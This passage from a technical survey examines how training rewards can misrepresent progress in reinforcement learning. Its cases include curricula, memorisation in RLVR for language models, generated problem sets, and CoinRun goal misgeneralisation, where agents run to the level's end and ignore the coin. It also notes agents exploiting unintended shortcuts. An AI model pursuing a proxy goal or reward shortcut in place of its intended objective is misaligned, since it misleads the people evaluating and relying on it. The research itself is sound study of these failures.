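where R is the average reward on the full data set. With ε = 0.75, a model that improves from R = 0.30 to R = 0.80 moves the logged reward from 0.45 to 0.575. A gain of 50 percentage points appears as one of 12.5, and the logged reward cannot leave the range from 0.375 to 0.625. In practice the average of the replayed prompts is not exactly 0.5. The model may have improved since it last answered them, partly because it trained on them.

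Other methods generate responses to more prompts than they need and discard the prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. This can make the training curve flat even as the model improves. Suppose the model always solves 50% of the prompts, never solves 30%, and solves the remaining 20% half of the time. The average reward is 0.6 over all prompts but 0.5 over those that are kept. If the shares later become 80%, 10% and 10%, the average over all prompts rises to 0.85, while the average over the kept prompts is still 0.5.

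Baroian and Berger judged their models by average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose faster at first with Prompt Replay than without it, then levelled off. In two of the three main comparisons, they ran the baseline for longer, and it levelled off about two percentage points higher. They suspect that they reused prompts too aggressively and that the models overfitted to a small number of them. They ran each configuration only once, so a two-point difference could also be due to chance.

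### A separate stream of uniform draws

The most reliable remedy is to keep some episodes out of the curriculum. An experimenter can reserve one in 20 environments for instances drawn from p(c), as if there were no curriculum, and plot their returns separately. In a run of 2 million episodes, this yields about 100,000 test episodes. These environments need their own random number sequence, and their results should not influence training or the choice of instances.

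The results used to select an instance should not also be used to measure it. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of 2,000 terrains, where the robot has a 50% chance of success on each. After four attempts per terrain, the worst quarter has an average success rate of 0.19, purely by bad luck. To avoid this, they rank the terrains on one set of episodes and score them on another. The same caution applies to levels and prompts that enter a buffer because of their latest results.

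Some curricula already include instances that can serve as a fair test. When Prioritized Level Replay has an unlimited supply of levels, it draws new ones from the full distribution, and their returns are a fair test if logged separately from the replays. In Prompt Replay, at least 8 of the 32 prompts in each batch come from the full data set. If the sampler goes through all 13,000 prompts of the smaller data set before repeating any, those 8 are new to the model for about 1,600 steps. After that, they measure performance on a fixed set. With methods that discard groups, the experimenter can log the reward before filtering without generating any extra responses.

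### Reweighting the returns

If the experimenter knows the probabilities qₖ(c), it is also possible to correct the curve afterwards. The correction multiplies each return by the weight p(c)/qₖ(c), which is large for instances that the curriculum draws too rarely. The expected value is then

Σ qₖ(c) · [p(c)/qₖ(c)] · V(πₖ, c) = Σ p(c) V(πₖ, c) = R(πₖ),

where the sums run over all contexts with p(c) above zero.

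In the maze example, suppose the generator's own mix is 80% easy and 20% hard, and the curriculum has reversed it. Each easy maze gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each hard one a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The corrected average is

0.2 × 4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.78,

which is the policy's true score.

The correction reduces precision. Over 1,000 episodes, the weighted average has a standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.013 for 1,000 uniform draws. Most of the extra noise arises because the number of easy mazes varies and each one counts four times. Calculating the success rate separately for easy and hard mazes, then combining the two rates in the proportions 80 to 20, lowers the standard deviation to 0.017. This works only if the curriculum picks mazes at random within each difficulty. Prioritized Level Replay does not, because it favours particular levels.

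Weighting cannot recover the score on instances that the curriculum never draws. If it drops hard mazes, the easy ones contribute 0.72 to the true score and the hard ones could add anything from 0 to 0.2, so the true score lies between 72% and 92%. Baroian and Berger keep drawing from the full data set, partly because a model that trains only on prompts of medium difficulty may forget how to solve the easy ones and gets no chance to start learning the hard ones.

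Reweighting also fails if the selection depends on the outcome of the episode. When a filter discards groups in which all 16 responses are correct, a prompt with a true success rate of 95% averages 91% in the remaining groups. Weighting prompts by how often they appear does not correct this bias, because it is in the results kept for each prompt.

Weights that make each level in a replay buffer count equally give the average return on those levels, which the agent may have memorised. Estimating the return on the full distribution requires weights that use each level's probability under the generator. With 2³² possible levels, 4,000 in the buffer and replays in half of all episodes, a new level gets a weight of about 2 and a typical replayed one about 0.000002. The resulting estimate is almost entirely the average return on new levels.

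## Fixed and generated problem sets in reinforcement learning for language models

Most runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a language model's answers, use a fixed set of problems. The model is then much like an agent trained on 500 game levels. Two common sets are GSM8K, with 8,500 grade-school word problems, and MATH, with 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions. The training program goes through the set in batches repeatedly, and each complete pass is an epoch. The model usually writes several responses to each prompt. With five responses per prompt, five epochs give it 25 attempts at every problem.

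Every prompt is new during the first epoch, so if the order is random, each reward is a fair test of the current model on problems from the same source, as in progressive validation. Memorised answers can raise the reward only from the second epoch on, so a jump at that point may be a sign of memorisation.

Repeating training problems could leave a model worse at new problems than training on a larger set would. It could also raise the training reward above the model's score on new problems. These effects are separate, and most studies of language models have measured only the first.

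### Up to 25 repetitions

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied how much of it was repetition. They drew random subsets from a collection of more than 50,000 mathematics problems and went through each subset τ times, so that

number of different problems × τ = total.

If the total were 50,000, for example, τ = 25 would mean 2,000 different problems and τ = 100 would mean 500. The share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong hardly changed up to τ = 25, but the model clearly overfitted at τ = 100. Tan and colleagues conclude that the total amount of training matters more than the number of different problems, as long as the repetition is moderate.

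Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar result when they compared repeated and fresh images. But a stable test score does not show that the training reward was accurate. The reward in these reinforcement-learning runs would have been hard to interpret even without memorisation, because every pass went from easy problems to hard ones. It would tend to fall during each pass and jump at the start of the next.

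In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on 100,000 problems for up to 32 epochs. Accuracy on test problems peaked after 8 to 16 epochs and then levelled off. But the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell sharply after 4 epochs.

Average reward can hide such a loss. A model that solves each problem 20% of the time has an average reward of 0.2, and it solves 97% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. If after training it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its average reward rises to 0.5, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 16 attempts drops to 50%. A training curve plots average reward, so it would show only the improvement.

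In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained language models on a single repeated problem. According to *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), that work shows that one example can recover most of the gains from RLVR. The training curve is almost useless in this setting, because once the model reliably solves its one problem, the reward stays at 1 whatever happens to its performance on other problems.

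Training on a very small problem set can lower a model's accuracy. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on fixed sets of 100, 200 or 500 generated problems. One task was counting, such as finding how many integers from 1 to 100 are even and divisible by 3. After training on 100 easy counting problems, the model solved 21.9% of the test problems, down from 31.3% before training. When trained on 100 problems of mixed difficulty instead, it solved 44.2%.

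Memorisation probably did not cause the failure on the easy set. The run became unstable halfway through, with gradients more than 850 times their usual size, and the reward on held-out easy problems fell from 0.89 to 0.59. Bauer and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so a second run might have gone better.

### Training on the test questions

The most direct evidence on inflation comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another copy, the "oracle", on its test questions, then gave both copies the test questions. If A_train and A_test are the two accuracies, their Oracle Performance Gap is

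OPG = (A_test − A_train) / A_test.

They used two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models, with three and seven billion parameters (3B and 7B). Besides GSM8K and MATH, the benchmarks were DeepScaler, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and HeadQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams. The models trained with GRPO for five epochs, with five responses per prompt. Each accuracy, in per cent, is an average over ten evaluation runs:

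| Benchmark and model | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 |
| MATH, 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77 |
| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |
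| HeadQA, 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49 |
| HeadQA, 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

A training curve on those questions would end at roughly the oracle's accuracy. The column to the left of the oracle's shows the accuracy of a similar model that has not seen the questions. The difference is an estimate of the inflation, and it never exceeds one percentage point, compared with a gap of 27 points for the small CoinRun network with 500 levels.

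The gaps stayed about as small with another learning algorithm, with a model from the Llama family and on three further question sets. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty for drifting from the original model, the gaps ranged from 0.25% to 1.58%.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given solutions, gave different results. On MATH, the 7B model scored 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test questions but only 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training questions. On GSM8K, the two scores were 79.0% and 75.4%. The HeadQA comparison is less trustworthy because the fine-tuned oracles' reported scores are identical to those of the untrained models, which looks like a copying error.

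Chen, Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that these benchmarks are inadequate. They argue that a test that gives no advantage to a model trained on it cannot separate generalisation from pattern matching, but an agent trained on unlimited CoinRun levels would also gain nothing from practising on the test levels, because it would already have learned the general skill. The 7B model that trained on the MATH test questions still got 26% of them wrong, so it hadn't stored all the answers. One would expect a gap near zero if neither copy memorised much and both learned the same things.

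Two features of the design also favour a small gap. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which may discard later, more overfitted ones. The test sets were also much smaller than the training sets, so the oracle received fewer updates in five epochs. To check the effect of set size, the researchers trained on 10%, 20% and 50% of the training questions. The 7B model's scores on MATH varied little, staying between 73.0% and 74.0%.

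### Three stress tests

For the difficulty test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, sorted MATH problems into five levels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate specialist on each level and tested all five specialists on the training problems of every level. These are the results for the 7B model, in per cent:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
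| Before training | 95.5 | 87.5 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 52.0 |
| Specialist for this level | 97.0 | 91.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 64.0 |
| Average of the other four | 94.4 | 90.1 | 79.9 | 74.4 | 54.9 |

The specialist's lead is 1 to 3 points on the two easiest levels and 9 points on the hardest. The lead could come from memorised answers or from a skill that only hard problems teach, and testing on new problems of the same level should distinguish the two explanations. In a follow-up experiment with a separate test set, the 7B model trained on level 5 solved 52.5% of new level-5 problems, against 50.0% before training. The gain was 12 points on practised problems but 2.5 on new ones, which looks like memorisation.

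But the 3B model showed the reverse, gaining 3 points on its level-5 training problems and 25 on new ones. The scores on new problems are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 problems per level and therefore a standard error of about 8 points. The researchers also used this test set to choose the checkpoints, so these results don't settle the question.

They also report that training on hard problems transfers to easy ones but not the other way round. The 7B results are weaker support for this than they seem, because the untrained model already scored 95.5% on level 1 and the level-5 specialist scored 94.5%.

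The distribution test measured how far the benefit of training extends. Chen, Zhang and colleagues pooled 44,785 problems, trained on 2,000 that were similar in meaning, and tested on five groups at increasing distance from these. The 7B model improved by 7.25 points on the closest group, then by 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 points on the farthest. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. The steady decline is convincing, but the losses are less so, because each group had 80 problems and 2.5 points correspond to two of them.

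For the counterfactual test, Gemini rewrote MATH problems so that each stated an invented rule, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. A response counted as correct only if it followed that rule. The 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on rewritten ones, and the 3B model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop.

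Chen, Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that the models recite rules instead of reasoning. But the 7B model applied the invented rule in two fifths of cases, and without a score for the untrained model, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning strengthened or weakened the habit of reciting. These results don't contradict the small gaps in the main experiment, because a model can do equally well on practised and new questions of one kind and still do badly on a different kind.

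### Why the gap is smaller than in games

One likely reason is that language models attempt each problem far fewer times. A CoinRun agent with 500 levels plays each one about 4,000 times, whereas the models in the oracle experiment made 25 attempts per problem. With 16,000 levels, a CoinRun agent plays each one about 125 times, and the deeper network's gap was only 0.3 points. The overfitting that Tan and colleagues saw after 100 passes also fits this explanation.

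Pretraining also matters, because a game agent usually starts with a random network and has to learn everything from its levels, while the 7B model could already solve 68.8% of the MATH test questions. Training on those questions raised this to 74.0%, so memorisation could hardly have inflated the score by more than 5.2 points. The single-example result also suggests that RLVR largely makes existing abilities more reliable. But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because on HeadQA the 7B model gained 23 points and almost all of the gain carried over to new questions.

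Some answers are also hard to memorise by trial and error, because RLVR reinforces only correct responses that the model has produced. An agent guessing in the four-door game is right in a quarter of its attempts, but a model guessing a whole number from 0 to 999 is right once in 1,000, so if it cannot solve the problem it rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the answer directly, which may be why its gaps were larger. But multiple-choice questions are much easier to guess, and HeadQA also had small gaps.

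Pretraining may also have included the benchmarks. If both the training and the test questions were in a model's pretraining data, the gap between its scores on them will be small because neither set is new. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue against leakage because the trained models clearly outperform the untrained ones. But training could also make a model reproduce partly memorized solutions more reliably, so the improvement doesn't rule out leakage.

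Few attempts and a strong starting point are probably the main reasons, but these studies do not separate their effects. A version of Zhang and colleagues' maze experiment with random rewards would help. If a model trained for hundreds of epochs on questions with deliberately wrong answer keys, any rise in its reward would have to come from memorisation.

### Low reward, good model

Training reward can mislead even without memorisation. Chen, Jiao and colleagues compared ways of choosing training problems for a 7B mathematics model. They scored 17,186 problems by how strongly each activated 46 attention heads, network components that seemed especially important for reasoning. They trained separate models on the top, middle and bottom tenths of this ranking. They also trained models on several other selections, including LIMR, a published set of 1,389 problems from a different, Olympiad-level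 pool. The five main test benchmarks included GSM8K and AIME 2024, a difficult competition.

| Training problems | Training reward at step 1,000 | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.775 | 85.4 | 15.4 |
| Middle tenth | 0.485 | 83.5 | 17.1 |
| Random tenth | 0.470 | 83.8 | 16.5 |
| Top tenth | 0.362 | 84.3 | 16.6 |
| Top tenth, using 46 random heads | 0.296 | 85.7 | 15.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 0.265 | 85.8 | 14.9 |
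| All problems | 0.200 | 83.7 | 17.5 |

The correlation between training reward and benchmark accuracy was −0.18 across all runs and +0.03 across the averages of the seven selections. The selections account for 29 runs, and a correlation over that many runs must be about 0.37 in size to differ significantly from zero, so the data show no clear relationship. Chen, Jiao and colleagues stress that the bottom tenth had a low reward and the best GSM8K score, but LIMR had the highest reward and beat the random tenth on four of the five main benchmarks.

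Repetition cannot explain the mismatch, because a run of 1,000 steps covered only 58% of its 1,718 problems and never finished the first epoch. Each reward fairly measured the current model's performance, but each selection contained different problems. As with a curriculum, differences between the curves therefore reflect the problems as well as the models.

The rewards are also noisy. A random tenth of the pool has the same mix of problems as the whole pool, and neither kind of run repeated a problem, so their rewards should be about equal, but they were 0.470 and 0.200. The runs used roughly one problem per step, so the reward at any single step depends on very few problems.

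On some problem sets, the training curve can't change much. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, pooled about 78,000 open mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. The model solved 81.5% of the problems on every attempt and 6.3% on none. Only the remaining 12.2% could produce a learning signal in GRPO, which is why many training runs filter their prompts.

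If the model solves the problems in between half the time, its average reward starts at 0.876. Learning to solve all of them reliably would raise it to only 0.937. A nearly flat curve on this set could therefore reflect anything from no progress to reliably solving every problem the model could learn from.

Training on the full collection raised the model's average on eight mathematics benchmarks by 1.1 points, and training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8. Lu and colleagues then built new problems from the hard ones. A stronger model breaks each hard problem into simpler parts, writes new and harder variants of the simplest parts, and combines them into new problems that require similar reasoning. The method keeps only problems that the model being trained solves in some but not all of its eight attempts. Training on these problems raised the average by 8.6 points, from 61.2%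 to 69.8%.

### Reasoning Gym and the supply of new problems

Other projects generate problems with ordinary programs. The best-known collection, *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), has more than 100 generators for tasks in areas such as algebra, logic, graphs and games, each with a program that checks the answers. Settings such as word length or the number of nodes in a graph control the difficulty. An experimenter can generate the problems during the run, so they could have appeared in the pretraining data only by coincidence.

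Stojanovski and colleagues write that the design removes concerns about memorisation by ensuring that no two instances are identical. This is nearly true for generators with many possible outputs, but random draws can repeat unless the program keeps a record of earlier ones, and some settings allow few outputs. In one of their experiments, a model has to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words. There are only 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings, and perhaps a thousand of them are English words. With 1,000 equally likely words, a repeat becomes more likely than not after 38 draws, and 5,000 draws would contain only about 993 different words.

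A model could memorise these reversals. Its reward would accurately measure its performance on three-letter words but give little evidence of its performance on longer ones. Problems can also differ in wording or numbers and still be essentially the same. Lu and colleagues object that hand-written generators often vary surface details but keep the structure of the reasoning fixed.

The reversal experiment compared a curriculum with uniform draws from all word lengths. The curriculum lengthened the words whenever the model's performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. Reward rose faster and ended higher with the curriculum, but the two models were practising on different words, so their rewards alone were not enough to tell which was better. Stojanovski and colleagues therefore tested both on the same 500 held-out examples of all lengths, and the model trained with the curriculum scored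 higher there too.

The logged reward in these experiments includes credit for format. A correct answer earns 1.0, and proper formatting adds 0.2. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly throughout training, while the share of properly formatted responses rises from 20% to 100%. Its reward rises from 0.34 to 0.50 although its accuracy hasn't changed. Logging correctness separately avoids this problem. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the sharp early rise in their curves to format, and report accuracy alone in their evaluations. Bauer and colleagues' counting reward also included a format bonus and a penalty for long reasoning.

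Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on some categories of tasks and tested it on others to see whether the skills transferred. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Some scores fell slightly. For example, training on algebra lowered the score on visual puzzles by 2.3 points. Part of the geometry gain may come from the model learning to format its answers so that the checker can parse them.

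The results on ordinary benchmarks were mixed. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, the Qwen model's score on MATH rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 points. On GSM8K, both models gained 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

### Problems that get harder with the model

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 problem generators with checkers, which it calls environments, and adjusts their difficulty to the model's progress. Each environment starts at level 0 and draws its problems evenly from a range of levels. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest level and solved at least 90% of them, the program adds the next level, and it drops the lowest level when the range becomes too wide.

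As with other curricula, the reward tends to fall just when the model has made progress. The highest level reached is a better sign of progress within one environment, but levels are not comparable across environments.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a small model that had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on a fixed set of about 136,000 problems, until its performance levelled off. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing on the fixed set for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by 0.49 percentage points.

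This comparison does not isolate the effect of new instances, because the environments also introduced new kinds of tasks and adaptive difficulty. In a more controlled experiment, Zeng and colleagues generated new problems throughout and changed only the difficulty rule. On sorting and multiplication, a model trained only on difficulty levels 0 and 1 soon solved every problem and stopped learning. When levels ranged from 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable for the model, and it learned slowly. Adaptive difficulty worked better than either fixed range.

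A supply of new problems therefore does not guarantee further learning, even if it prevents memorized answers from inflating the training reward. The variety of tasks also matters. When Zeng and colleagues increased the number of training environments from 1 to 256, performance on 50 held-out environments improved for all four models they tried, although a single environment could already generate unlimited problems.

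## What new instances from one generator cannot show

A training curve on fresh instances estimates R(π), the average return over the instance distribution p(c), which the generator alone determines. The curve therefore measures in-distribution generalisation, meaning performance on new instances from the training distribution. An agent that solves 99% of fresh RandomMazes can solve mazes up to 25 cells wide that Kruskal's algorithm built. Its success on other mazes depends on how much they resemble these.

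The training curve can mislead if the generator varies only surface details, if every instance has the same misleading regularity, or if the average hides complete failure on a few instances.

In the simplest case, the generator varies only the surface of the problem. Suppose it paints the walls of a single maze in new colours for every episode. With 2³² colour schemes, instances practically never repeat, and a hash of the starting state would differ at nearly every reset. But an agent can learn the one route by heart and score 1. The curve correctly shows that the agent solves new instances from this generator, but they are new only in colour. The experimenter cannot detect this by counting distinct instances and has to check what the generator varies.

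### Generated and human-designed levels

Justesen and colleagues warn that training on generated levels can lead to "overfitting on a higher level", meaning overfitting to the distribution of levels the generator produces. They trained agents on four arcade games, with a new level in every episode. Some agents trained at the highest difficulty throughout, while others followed a curriculum that made the levels slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss. They then tested the agents on 30 other generated levels at the highest difficulty and on five human-designed levels per game.

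The table gives mean scores, with the five human-designed levels averaged:

| Game and training | Random play, generated | Trained agent, generated | Random play, human-designed | Trained agent, human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda, highest difficulty | 0.22 | 4.38 | 0.09 | 1.39 |
| Zelda, curriculum | 0.22 | 4.51 | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| Frogs, curriculum | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Solarfox, highest difficulty | −4.55 | 32.43 | −2.51 | 28.39 |
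| Boulderdash, highest difficulty | 3.71 | 8.32 | 2.05 | 6.97 |

In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the agent won 57% of the generated levels and none of the five human-designed ones. One human-designed level has a river on the starting row, a layout the generator never produces. Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain the failures on the other four.

The two Zelda agents score almost the same on generated levels, but the one that trained with the curriculum does much better on human-designed levels. Another agent trained on only four of the human-designed levels and scored 1.91 on the fifth. The two agents in the table scored −0.29 and 0.88 on that level, although they had trained for longer and on far more levels. One test level is weak evidence, but training on a few levels of the kind used in the test may help more than training on an unlimited number of slightly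 different ones.

The Solarfox agent did nearly as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones, though this result comes from a single training run. In Boulderdash, the trained agent and random play both scored lower on human-designed levels. The agent beat random play by 4.6 points on generated levels and by 4.9 on human-designed ones, so the little it learned seems to have carried over.

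Justesen and colleagues conclude that transfer depends heavily on the design of the generator. To compare generated levels with human-designed ones, they reduced each level to two coordinates and plotted the human-designed levels alongside 1,000 generated ones for each game. Distance between the two kinds of level in these plots predicts the agent's scores poorly. All five human-designed Boulderdash levels lie far from the generated ones, but the agent still beat random play on them. Four of the five Frogs levels lie near a small cluster of generated ones, and the agent won none of them. The two coordinates probably leave out much of what matters in play.

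### The coin at the end of every level

In the original CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues put the coin at the far right of every level. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that runs to the right-hand end therefore behave the same way. If π₁ and π₂ are their policies, then

V(π₁, c) = V(π₂, c) for every level c that the generator can produce,

so R(π₁) = R(π₂). More levels only make the estimate of this shared value more precise. A held-out test with the same generator cannot separate the two policies either.

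Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent learns to reach the coin or the end of the level. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal from the one the reward specified.

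The score alone can make this failure look like partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple policy that always moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its way. Its small advantage over the simple policy may come from avoiding monsters and holes.

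Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic, the part of a PPO agent that predicts future return. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's prediction typically peaked just before the wall. The policy and the critic had apparently learned different regularities, neither of them based on the coin.

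Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the agents miss it far less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The remedy worked less well in a maze game, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner improved the results, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

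Sometimes the training instances don't determine which behaviour is right. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about the shape and not the colour.

### Rare failures behind a high average

An average can also hide failures on instances that the generator does produce. Suppose two agents each solve 95% of new mazes. Agent A has a 95% chance in every maze. Agent B always solves mazes without a long dead end, which make up 95% of the distribution, and never solves the others. Their expected returns are

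A: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

B: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

The noise in the curve does not distinguish the two agents either. If each maze comes up only once and the policies stay fixed, each agent produces a sequence of independent results, each with a 95% chance of success. No number of episodes would show which agent produced a given sequence, unless the program also recorded something about the mazes.

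Replaying each agent's failed mazes would distinguish the two agents, because agent A would solve 95% of them and agent B would solve none. This test requires stored seeds, a frozen policy, and some randomness in the policy's actions or in the environment. If everything is deterministic, any agent will fail the same maze again. The evaluator then has to look for what the failed mazes have in common, for example by calculating the success rate separately for each maze size or dead-end length.

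The difference between the agents matters as soon as the mix of mazes changes. If half the mazes have long dead ends, agent A still solves 95%, but agent B solves only 50%.

Rare failures may not appear in a test at all. If the agent fails on one maze in 1,000, a test on 1,000 mazes has a 37% chance of including no such maze. Even a perfect score on 1,000 mazes only rules out failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

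*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how rare failures and misleading regularities are connected. Suppose the true goal and a proxy, such as running to the right, call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training that only gets within ε of the best average can therefore end with this policy if α is no larger than ε.

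After training, such levels may be much more common. If their share rises to β, and a policy that pursues the proxy loses more than C on each, its average loss exceeds βC. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training loses more than 0.45 afterwards.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. The CoinRun agents learned to seek the coin from only 2% of levels, although ignoring it would have barely lowered their success rate. An agent that ignored the coin, solved every ordinary level and solved 59% of the rest, the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured, would have fallen short of a perfect score by 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8 percentage points. That difference would be hard to notice on a training curve.

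Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the best possible return on a level minus the policy's return. An agent that ignores the cheese and heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, the practical methods led to less misgeneralisation than training on a fixed distribution, but did not always prevent it.

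The method requires a generator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that is correct in them. It could not help in the original CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level.

### Seeds and controllable factors

Langosco and colleagues had to modify CoinRun's generator to move the coin, because changing the seed could not move it. Kirk and colleagues object more broadly to benchmarks that offer only seeds, because the experimenter can choose how many instances to train on but not how the test instances differ from them. To test whether an agent copes with more enemies or lower friction, someone has to label the generated instances or work out how the generator produces them. Researchers can therefore learn little from a low score about which difficulty caused it, and they cannot easily work on one problem at a time.

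Kirk and colleagues consider generators necessary for producing enough variety, but they recommend combining them with factors that the researcher can set directly. In Obstacle Tower, for example, a program generates the floor layouts, but the researcher can control the visual features. MiniHack lets researchers specify as much of a dungeon as they like and generates the rest.

The case for broad generators is that performing well in-distribution can itself be hard. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) presents a survival game with generated three-dimensional worlds, where an agent has to find food while dealing with cliffs, predators and locked doors. The game has 16 basic tasks, such as climbing or throwing, and four that combine several skills. No world appeared twice in training, so memorising worlds could not help.

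On a scale where random play scores 0 and the average human player scores 1, the best agent averaged 0.27 on the basic tasks and 0.04 on the combined ones. It had trained only on the basic tasks, so the combined tasks were a new kind of problem for it. But agents that trained on all 20 tasks did no better on the combined ones, which suggests that those tasks were hard even for agents that had trained on them.

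A score of 0.04 shows that in-distribution tests are not always easy. It does not answer Kirk and colleagues' complaint, because it does not identify the missing skill. High scores can be ambiguous too. Some agents learned to open doors by jumping while holding the latch, rather than by lifting it.

Albrecht and colleagues provide what Kirk and colleagues ask for, because researchers can control each factor in Avalon separately, such as the width of a gap or the number of predators. The standard benchmark mainly varies the terrain and leaves most other variation switched off. Albrecht and colleagues warn that success on Avalon would not show that generalisation is solved, because the real world is far more complex.

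### Testing outside the training range

With controllable factors, an experimenter can train on one range of values and test on another. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with six simulated control tasks. Each task has three versions:

- In the fixed version (D), physical properties such as mass and friction always have their default values.
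- In the random version (R), the program draws new values from a range around the defaults at every reset.
- In the extreme version (E), it draws them from just below or just above that range.

Training and testing on R is per-episode resampling, and Packer and colleagues call the resulting success rate interpolation. Their extrapolation score combines three other tests. If DR is the success rate of an agent trained on D and tested on R, and so on, the score is the geometric mean

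(DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

Success rates of 90%, 40% and 60%, for example, give 60%. If any of the three is zero, so is the score.

These are the results for PPO with a simple network, in per cent:

| Task | Trained and tested on D | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 |
| Hopper | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| MountainCar | 100.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| Average of all six | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |

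In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, the success rate on fresh instances is 95% and the extrapolation score is 38.5%. That score combines three success rates, but only RE describes an agent trained with resampling, since DR and DE come from agents trained on the fixed version. An RE of 95% would give the same score if the other two rates were about 25%. RE is therefore needed on its own to show how far a resampled agent's skill extends.

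Extreme values do not necessarily make a task harder. In MountainCar, the agent has to drive a car up a hill, and the extreme version includes many light cars with strong engines, which make the task easier. Packer and colleagues confirmed this by plotting the reward against the car's mass and engine force.

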